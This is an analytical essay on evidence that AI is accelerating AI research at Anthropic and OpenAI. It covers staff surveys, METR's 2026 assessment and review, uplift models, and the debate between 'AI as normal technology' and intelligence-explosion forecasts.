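AI companies rarely publish data like this about their own researchers, so much of the evidence comes from surveys. In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who reported a 50% productivity boost, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. The reported gains then rose quickly. In a survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, estimates of the productivity multiplier ranged from 1.3 to 8, with a median of 2, according to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. By spring 2026, a poll of about 130 staff put the multiplier for Claude Mythos Preview at 4.

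Redwood Research doubts that the fourfold figure is literally true. If it were, AI would help Anthropic as much as having each of its technical staff work four times as fast without AI.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a much lower overall speedup of 15% to 20% in the company's work from coding models. This may be closer to the staff's answers than it looks, because if labor has a weight of one third in research, as in the growth models, doubling everyone's productivity raises total research effort by about 26%.

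Anthropic also used the survey of 16 staff to argue that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes it on several grounds:

- Sixteen people are too few to provide much evidence.
- The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, which could mean 1% or 49%.
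- The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help decide whether to rule out a dangerous level of capability, and the key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five people at first gave the model a better chance, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers. One never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person as a no, as METR notes in the original version of the review.

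METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this mainly on evidence from outside the survey. The survey's flaws in framing and follow-up would tend to make the model look less capable. Self-reported speed probably errs in the other direction, so the same survey could understate what AI can do alone and overstate how much it helps people.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to reduce that second error by asking about value as well as speed. With AI, a researcher might build a data display in an hour instead of a week, but the gain in value is tiny if the display hardly matters. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the rest of the sample may lean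 toward people with strong views about AI.

### Eight times the code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, tries to estimate the research speedup this implies. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Suppose that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and reading results, and that AI helps only with the code. Let M be the increase in code and β the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. In the simplest model, their uplift is:

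U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This model assumes an elasticity of 1 between code and other work, but Kwa also tested values of 0.5 and 2. At 0.5, researchers who code faster shift their time to other work. To produce eight times the code, they need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive, and the time they save brings their uplift to 2.75. At 2, they spend more time coding, so they need only a 4.8-fold gain per hour, and their uplift is 2.91.

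These results are so close by coincidence. Near an elasticity of 1, a small change in the elasticity shifts ln U in proportion to (ln M)²/2 − ln M. That expression is zero when M = e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8.

But the estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at 0.5, roughly the median of what people found reasonable. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, the uplift would be 1.9. Kwa also concedes that AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. After adjusting for this and for AI helping less with the most important code, Kwa gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code they barely need because AI makes it easy and fun.

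The GitHub data strengthen this last worry. Supervised agents multiplied lines of code there by 8.4, almost the same as at Anthropic, but multiplied releases by only 1.2. Open-source developers aren't AI researchers, and releases don't measure research. Still, the comparison shows that an eightfold rise in code can come with a much smaller rise in finished software. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 looks too high to me, though the model leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, and including that help would raise the estimate.

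Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for converting researchers' uplift into the speedup of research as a whole. It gives labor a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45, so an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 1.77. If labor's weight were one third, the factor would be 1.41. In November 2026, METR tried to estimate Anthropic's total acceleration more directly.

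### An experiment that people might join

The studies of developers show that AI greatly increases the amount of code people write, and probably makes them faster at programming. They provide much less evidence about research, where people also have to choose a question, wait for an experiment and work out what the result means. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it said the speedup in its own work was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

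METR has suggested running shorter trials with higher pay, using fixed tasks, or randomly choosing which developers may use AI at all. These changes could improve the estimates for programming, but most would still require some developers to work without AI. An AI company could avoid this by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the model from six months earlier. Each team would have the same compute and a couple of months to reduce the cost of training a model to a given score.

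Researchers would probably object less to an older model than to none. The result would also help measure how much extra research a company gets from a more capable model, which is the largest gap in Wu and colleagues' estimate of the feedback loop. The company would have to keep some teams on the older model for two months, and it would need many teams because research projects vary widely in how well they go.

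## Measurements from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

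METR's estimate measures how fast the models improve, while the studies of developers measured how fast people work. The estimate therefore already accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for chips or pursuing ideas that fail. This makes it more relevant to the feedback loop than any count of code, but outsiders can check very little of it.

### Eleven weeks of access

The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

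*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the limits on METR's access. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact any non-public information from the published report. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers where a redaction mattered.

The scores of unreleased models matter because a company's researchers use a model before the public does, and sometimes use one the public never gets. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

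### How much faster

The public part of the estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, there was roughly as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The spacing between scores also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

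When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was improving at the time, making the later speedup look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so adding theirs distorts the comparison.

METR's overall judgment of "about twice" also draws on evidence it could not publish. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, the kind a computer or language model can grade.

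### What caused the speedup

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, even without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. But dprkay points out that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

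METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, mention compute and data among the possible limits. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. METR's finding also covers only a year, so it would be consistent with a shortage of experiment compute that starts to slow progress once AI does most of the research.

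METR wrote that AI could not make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", meaning early hints that it might soon do so.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that tie safety measures to what its models can do. The July 2026 version includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes its two conditions:

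1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

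On the published index alone, the odds of meeting the threshold of 2 are close to even, since the central estimate is 1.9. However, the rule requires only that Anthropic *expect* a doubling and that AI be a *plausible* cause. Given a trend of 1.9 and a guess of 80%, it is hard to argue that these conditions are far from met.

Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious in public than in private. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would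 have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then, and that the public report understated the acceleration under way.

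### From a doubled pace to a tenfold researcher

Cotra argues that if AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

The first separates software from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add. Suppose a share s of past progress came from software. If overall progress becomes 1 + x times as fast while training compute grows as before, software progress has to become faster by a factor of:

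1 + x/s

For a doubling, x is 1. If software supplied half to two thirds of past progress, software now has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which is Cotra's range. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates labor from experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally and combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research effort is then the square root of the product of labor and experiment compute. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labor has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or a factor of about 4 to 9.

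The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this the uplift is about 10x, but warns that it could be substantially more or less. Her guess is close to the uplift of about 12x that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, though METR gave those polls very little weight.

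Cotra uses "uplift" to mean a gain in speed. A tenfold uplift would, in effect, give every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which would achieve more than having ten times as many researchers.

The table applies the first two steps to METR's range of estimates, assuming that AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress and that software supplied half to two thirds of past progress. The last column uses a labor weight of one third, as in the cautious version of the growth models.

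| Overall speedup | Software speedup due to AI | Uplift if labor has half the weight | Uplift if labor has a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.4–1.5 times | 1.8–2.2 times | 2.5–3.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.5–1.6 times | 2.2–2.7 times | 3.2–4.4 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.1–2.4 times | 4.3–6.0 times | 9–15 times |
| 3 times | 3.4–4.2 times | 12–18 times | 39–74 times |

A modest change in the headline figure greatly changes the productivity estimate. If the figure is 1.4, the estimate based on all developers' models, researchers are only two to three times as productive, which fits the estimate Kwa derived from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. The tenfold figure requires the full doubling, plus an allowance for harder problems, which Cotra does not derive.

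The last column is awkward for skeptics who think labor matters little in research. If they accept METR's main estimate and its 80% figure, they must conclude that AI has made researchers at least nine times as productive. To avoid that conclusion, they must reject one of those numbers or identify extra experiment compute that could explain the result instead. METR's public finding rules out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute.

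Even a tenfold uplift does not make the feedback loop self-sustaining under Wu and colleagues' formula, which requires a loop strength above 1. AECI has recently risen about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's reading of METR's chart. If those points are about as large as Epoch AI's, and the uplift grew from 1 to 10 in a year, then each point raised research labor by about 8%. That gives a strength of about 0.5, or half that if labor has Cotra's weight. The recent strength would be higher if most of the uplift came in the last few months.

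The pace can therefore double even if the loop is weak, but it stays doubled only if AI's uplift keeps growing fast enough. Cotra expects by default that it will, since better models should raise the uplift further. Naam estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, which implies that the uplift will grow too slowly.

### Which bottlenecks survive

In Davidson's three stages, better AI supplies more labor, that labor adds to research effort, and that effort improves AI. These stages show more precisely what METR's result changes.

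Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than before. A moderate rise in capability produced a large rise in quality-adjusted research labor.

The update on the second stage is smaller. In the strongest version of the bottleneck view, which Davidson has seen economists endorse, the scarcer input limits the rate of progress, so progress hardly speeds up if labor accelerates and compute does not. Davidson thinks a doubling due to labor rules this out.

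The formula for research effort from the section on bottlenecks narrowly supports that conclusion. If labor and compute have equal weight and σ is 0.5, research effort can never exceed twice its old level. METR's main estimate requires software to improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, which is slightly above that limit. At σ = 0.8, where the ceiling is 16, an uplift of 5 to 8 times would be enough. But if the true acceleration is only 1.4, σ = 0.5 is also possible, with an uplift of about 3 to 5. The result is therefore evidence against the lowest ceilings if the main estimate is roughly right, but it provides little evidence about a ceiling of 10 or 20.

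Davidson always found those higher ceilings more plausible, and thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. Algorithms that help only at large scale could be another obstacle. Anthropic's training runs kept growing all year, so its record cannot show how fast software would improve if they stopped growing. Davidson counts METR's failure to find upcoming bottlenecks as some evidence against this worry.

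Davidson updates slightly on the third stage. Some of the recent acceleration came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes on practice problems. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should update more on this stage, because if progress is faster, one of the stages must be stronger than they thought.

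That holds for the past year, but it will hold in the future only if similar gains continue. A new training method can make progress easy for two years and then stop producing gains, leaving the third stage no stronger than before. Much of the skeptical case against METR's result depends on this possibility.

### One speedup per company

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist makes that case in a comment on METR's report, posted to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The best ECI scores across all companies began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled and then stayed about constant.

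Coding agents were too weak to have caused the 2024 speedup, and nostalgebraist asks why the later one should have a different cause. The 2025 speedup may have come from Anthropic scaling up reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks a year after OpenAI did.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks non-AI factors played a large role in late 2025, but it disagrees about why the pace has stayed high.

OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if agents can nearly double a company's rate of progress, OpenAI's models should have started improving faster a second time. Nostalgebraist sees only one speedup at each company, and no sign that frontier models are improving at four times the original pace. This is the best public evidence against METR's 80% figure, but it is not decisive, because a second speedup at OpenAI could be recent or show up mainly in unreleased models.

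The two explanations also imply different outcomes for 2027. dprkay guesses that reinforcement learning already takes up so much of companies' training compute that its share may not be able to double again. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, Anthropic's pace should soon level off or drop. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve.

Salvaggio's objection about checkable tasks applies here too. Reinforcement learning with automatic grading trains models to produce the kind of answers that benchmarks count, and METR itself says the faster progress may not extend to messier work. This limits how far the result applies to research as a whole, but a gain in well-specified work can still speed up the engineering that takes up much of researchers' time.

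### A short record and a private index

METR's estimate covers one year and a small number of models, so a single exceptional model could account for much of it. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Including newer internal models raised Anthropic's previously published estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

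Those internal models weaken the single-step explanation but don't rule out a step. When dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos, the slope after it was still 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was around 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. A combination like this fits the data well and still leaves a substantial speedup, so the short record is a better argument for a lower estimate of the acceleration than for no acceleration.

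Anthropic builds the index itself, but this matters less because nostalgebraist also finds the late-2025 speedup in Epoch AI's own index, using only public models. Both indexes rely on benchmarks that people design in response to the latest models, and companies in turn train models in response to benchmarks. Dprkay suspects this may push the scores toward straight lines, whatever the underlying progress looks like.

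### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

METR published the AECI chart, so dprkay could redraw it, and readers can be reasonably confident that Anthropic's scores are rising faster. The redactions hide most of the reasoning behind the 80% and the finding on bottlenecks, which are the two claims that matter most for an intelligence explosion. Readers therefore have to take the cause of the faster rise largely on trust.

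Salvaggio notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and calls it "commissioned by Anthropic". Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic invited METR, which is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work. Anthropic may have wanted its progress to look fast to investors, but it also had a reason to report a factor below 2, as it did in August, because its safety threshold was set at 2.

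METR does not seem to have been seeking a dramatic result. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

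### How much research AI does alone

Both companies have also measured how much research AI does with little help. Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of its research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

If people no longer have to do 26% of the work and the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 1.35 times. The growth in the share is far more striking than its level, but five months of data can support very different forecasts. The share will reach 90% in about 13 months if it keeps rising by 5 percentage points a month, but in about 5 months if it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two data points. The remaining 10% may include the decisions that are hardest to delegate. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

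OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

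The same report counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday in OpenAI's research organization. Popular AI objects that this measures how long the agents run, and an agent can run all night without finding anything (*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, 2026). OpenAI itself warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity.

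A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on November 18 and covered how often agents succeed. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

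Naam and the writer Theo Jaffee read OpenAI's figures as signs of a weak loop. On the curve that METR uses, the 46% and Naam's 80% horizon of about 12 minutes imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The best models reach a working week on METR's own tasks, roughly 20 times as long, though the models and tasks differ. Naam stresses the slow growth of the internal horizon, which came while OpenAI's use of agents rose sharply.

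By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's chart, researchers at the 90th percentile were using $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. Even if the real cost is a tenth of the listed price, dprkay thinks OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings. The returns on AI labor are poor if OpenAI needs that much more of it for a modest gain in what agents can finish.

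Other readers see rapid improvement in the same reports. Mowshowitz considers the reports consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic. In this view, a system that completes nearly half of the multi-hour tasks alone is already valuable, because a researcher can start several at once, keep the successes and discard the failures. That works well when failures are quick to spot, as when the task is checking a training run, but a person might take longer to find a subtle error in inference code than to avoid making it.

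Naam focuses on how quickly agents take on longer tasks, which determines when they can work without people. The more optimistic reading is based on how much work agents already take over, which can speed up research even if the tasks they can complete barely get longer. OpenAI could measure the two separately by giving each new model the same set of internal tasks and publishing the success rate at every task length, along with the resources lost to failures.

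## Economic and historical evidence on how fast AI changes the world

Anthropic and OpenAI can give a new model to their own researchers as soon as it works. Hospitals, banks and government offices take much longer to adopt one, and some skeptics base their argument on that delay. These skeptics can accept that AI research may soon run mostly without people and still expect AI to take decades to change the world.

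Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. "Normal" is a broad category here, since it includes electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy by the same slow route as those technologies. In Narayanan's later wording, the route has four stages:

1. Developers improve the methods, for example by training a language model that writes better code.
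2. Companies turn the methods into products, such as coding agents.
3. Early adopters learn what the products are good for.
4. Firms, professions and laws reorganize around the technology. Narayanan calls this adaptation and expects it to take decades.

An intelligence explosion would speed up the first stage, the improvement of AI methods. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the other stages would stay slow no matter how fast methods improved, because the obstacles there lie outside the AI.

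Safety is one such obstacle. The company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had done well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so its good test scores partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

Practice can also be slow. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because mistakes on public roads can kill people. Much of the knowledge in an organization is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry, or even in each firm.

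### What electrification can teach

The main historical precedent is the electrification of factories. Factory owners first replaced steam with electricity, expecting it to be more efficient, and gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned the whole building around the production line, which they could do because electric power, unlike steam, could be delivered to wherever a machine stood. They also had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers. The economic historian Paul David, whose account Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, says the benefits were missing from productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station.

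*Engines of Power* (2021) gives similar dates, with the first industrial dynamo in the 1870s and the full effect on manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. It also shows that industries can adopt the same invention at very different speeds. Hearing aids contained transistors within a decade of the transistor's introduction, but the telephone industry, whose needs had inspired much of the research, took much longer to adopt them.

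Electricity's forty-year delay is one data point, and later technologies have raised productivity sooner. A December 2025 IMF feature describes the productivity gains from computing as unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early gains from steam. There is also reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. A factory owner had to tear out expensive equipment to try a new layout, whereas an office can try a new way of working with AI agents at fairly low cost, as *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. If the new way fails, the office can go back to the old one the next day.

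A more basic difference is that electric motors couldn't redesign the factory. People had to work out how to use the technology, which took much of the 40 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the view that advanced AI could solve its own deployment problems by learning on the job and adapting to each organization. If an AI can do this, it removes part of the fourth stage, and the comparison with electricity is much weaker.

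*Position: Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (2026) argues that however capable AI becomes, someone still has to decide when to use it and answer for the result. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century. Better technology exists and the delay is very costly, so the obstacle is a lack of agreement among the people in charge. A more capable AI might draft an excellent modernization plan, but the same people would still have to approve it.

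The disagreement is therefore about which delays come from ignorance (which AI could reduce) and which come from law, liability and conflicting interests. The two are hard to separate using historical evidence, because past technologies never reduced that ignorance by themselves.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but the users may ignore it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

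The guide says its framework would still hold if AI could improve itself, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems are partly external. But a footnote says the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. According to the guide, if the thesis is wrong, it will probably be wrong "wholesale" and not just in the details.

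Narayanan's July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, makes this caveat part of the main argument. The framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but distinguishes four achievements that people often conflate: self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. In Narayanan's view, none of them implies any of the others.

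The keynote also gives a reason why firms might be right to hold back. A firm can hand over tasks without checking the results if an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of them, but someone has to check everything if the agent fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task. Both agents would get the same benchmark score. When Narayanan's team measured consistency and other aspects of reliability separately, it found that reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years in which accuracy rose sharply.

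Unreliability explains slow adoption better than habit does, but it is also less permanent, because developers are trying to make AI more reliable. If they succeed, one of the main obstacles to adoption will disappear without any change in law or management.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their argument starts from the amount of thinking that goes into research.

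Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. By one estimate, AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because the number of chips available for running AI increases about 2.5-fold and better software lets each chip do about ten times as much. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does little of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people do, the total starts to grow at AI's pace.

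Research effort that grows 4% a year multiplies about 50-fold over a century. Making the same progress in ten years would take more than a 50-fold increase, because the work has less time to accumulate and many researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it would take at least a 600-fold increase.

They then assume a fairly pessimistic case in which AI matches human research effort just as training runs stop growing, and no software feedback loop appears. AI research effort would still grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Even if physical experiments and equipment raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, growth of about 2.5-fold a year would be enough to meet it over a decade.

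The allowance for physical work is the weakest step. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this work by multiplying the required thinking by ten, which assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If thinking and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, as in the production functions with σ below 1, research effort has a ceiling that more thinking cannot raise, and a thousandfold margin helps no more than a tenfold one.

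They give several reasons to expect a high ceiling. If experiments became the scarce input, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing and designing the best ones. AI could reanalyze old data and replace some experiments with simulations. People whose desk work AI had taken over could run experiments, and later robots could too. Progress could also average out to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved far enough.

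The last reason has looked stronger since the mathematical results of 2026, but it changes what the claim means. A decade that produced a century's worth of theorems but only ten years' worth of medical progress might count as a century of progress under some way of averaging across fields, but most people would hardly recognize it as one.

The need for people to build and run each new machine has always limited industrial growth. If AI could direct robots that do nearly all skilled manual work, factories could build more robots and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could then double every few years, or even every few months. They concede that the start would be gradual, because people would have to build the first robots and general-purpose robots still lacked dexterity in March 2025, when the pair compared it to that of an extremely drunk person.

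### Fodor's objections

James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, published a detailed criticism of MacAskill and Moorhouse in 2025. One of his objections is that they compare the growth of AI and human research effort unfairly. They count better chips and software as growth in AI research effort, but measure human effort mostly by the number of researchers, even though researchers also get better tools every year.

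This is correct, and the headline comparison has another flaw. The claim that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort comes from dividing 2,400% a year by 4% a year. Growth models measure effort in doublings, which gives a ratio of about 80. But the argument still holds after both corrections. Even if better tools made human effort grow by 50% a year, an AI workforce growing fivefold a year would soon make up most of the total.

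Fodor also objects that the sources of AI's growth depend on each other. If algorithms stop improving, investors will buy fewer chips, so the growth rate could drop much faster than it would if only one source failed. That would do more damage to the forecast, which needs rapid growth to last for a decade after AI matches human researchers. The evidence for a software feedback loop came from four narrow areas, such as programs that solve logic puzzles, and its data on machine learning covered ten years at most.

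Later evidence contradicts two other objections. Fodor knew of no case in which a language model had significantly accelerated any part of scientific research, but models did this in mathematics in 2026. Fodor also saw signs of a slowdown in the disappointing models of early 2025, but benchmark trends do not show one. Fodor's doubt that test scores predict skill across all of human thought is still reasonable.

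One of the essay's two authors replied, agreeing with much of this and putting the chance of a software-only explosion at perhaps 40%, but stressed that the essay did not predict a tenfold acceleration by 2030. Its main claim is about what happens after AI matches human researchers, whenever that may be. Evidence that AI is currently far from that point therefore supports a later date, but it reveals little about the decade that follows.

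### How long a drug takes

Medicine illustrates what the two camps disagree about. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of research and six years of trials that can't be shortened. If AI made the research instant, the drug would still take six years, a speedup of at most 1.7 times. This is an example of Amdahl's law. Even with instant research, a tenfold speedup would require cutting the trials to one year. Narayanan says that trials often take 10 to 15 years, longer than in this example.

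But the limit applies to the wait for each drug, and the number of drugs can grow much more than that wait can shrink. If AI found fifty good candidates in a month, all fifty could enter trials together and reach patients after the same six years, so progress would be slow at first and then very fast. The trials would need fifty times as many places, doctors and volunteers, unless AI chose candidates so well that far fewer failed.

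A six-year trial is a good argument against curing most diseases within two years of superintelligence, but a much weaker one against achieving a century of medical progress in the following twenty years.

### Adoption and output in 2026

AI adoption is still in its early stages. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported by Fortune (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026).

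The two surveys count different things. Most firms are small, and employees can use AI whether or not their firm reports using it. In both surveys, occasional use is much more widespread than heavy use. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

The AI boom has had only a small effect on US output so far, and the stock market accounts for at least as much of it as the building of data centers. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulated the boom with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But Furman assumes that 75% of this spending went to imports, which don't add to US output. The rest is about 0.3% of GDP, which is also roughly the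 spending's total effect on output in the simulation. Adding the stock market boom, which makes people feel richer and spend more, raises the effect to 0.6%.

Other models might give larger numbers. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it on data from calm periods.

More importantly, these estimates leave out productivity. Building a data center adds the same amount to GDP whether its chips later run an AI scientist or sit idle. Furman sees some signs that AI is making workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on analysis from June, also finds small effects. It attributes the recent pickup in productivity growth mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative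 AI.

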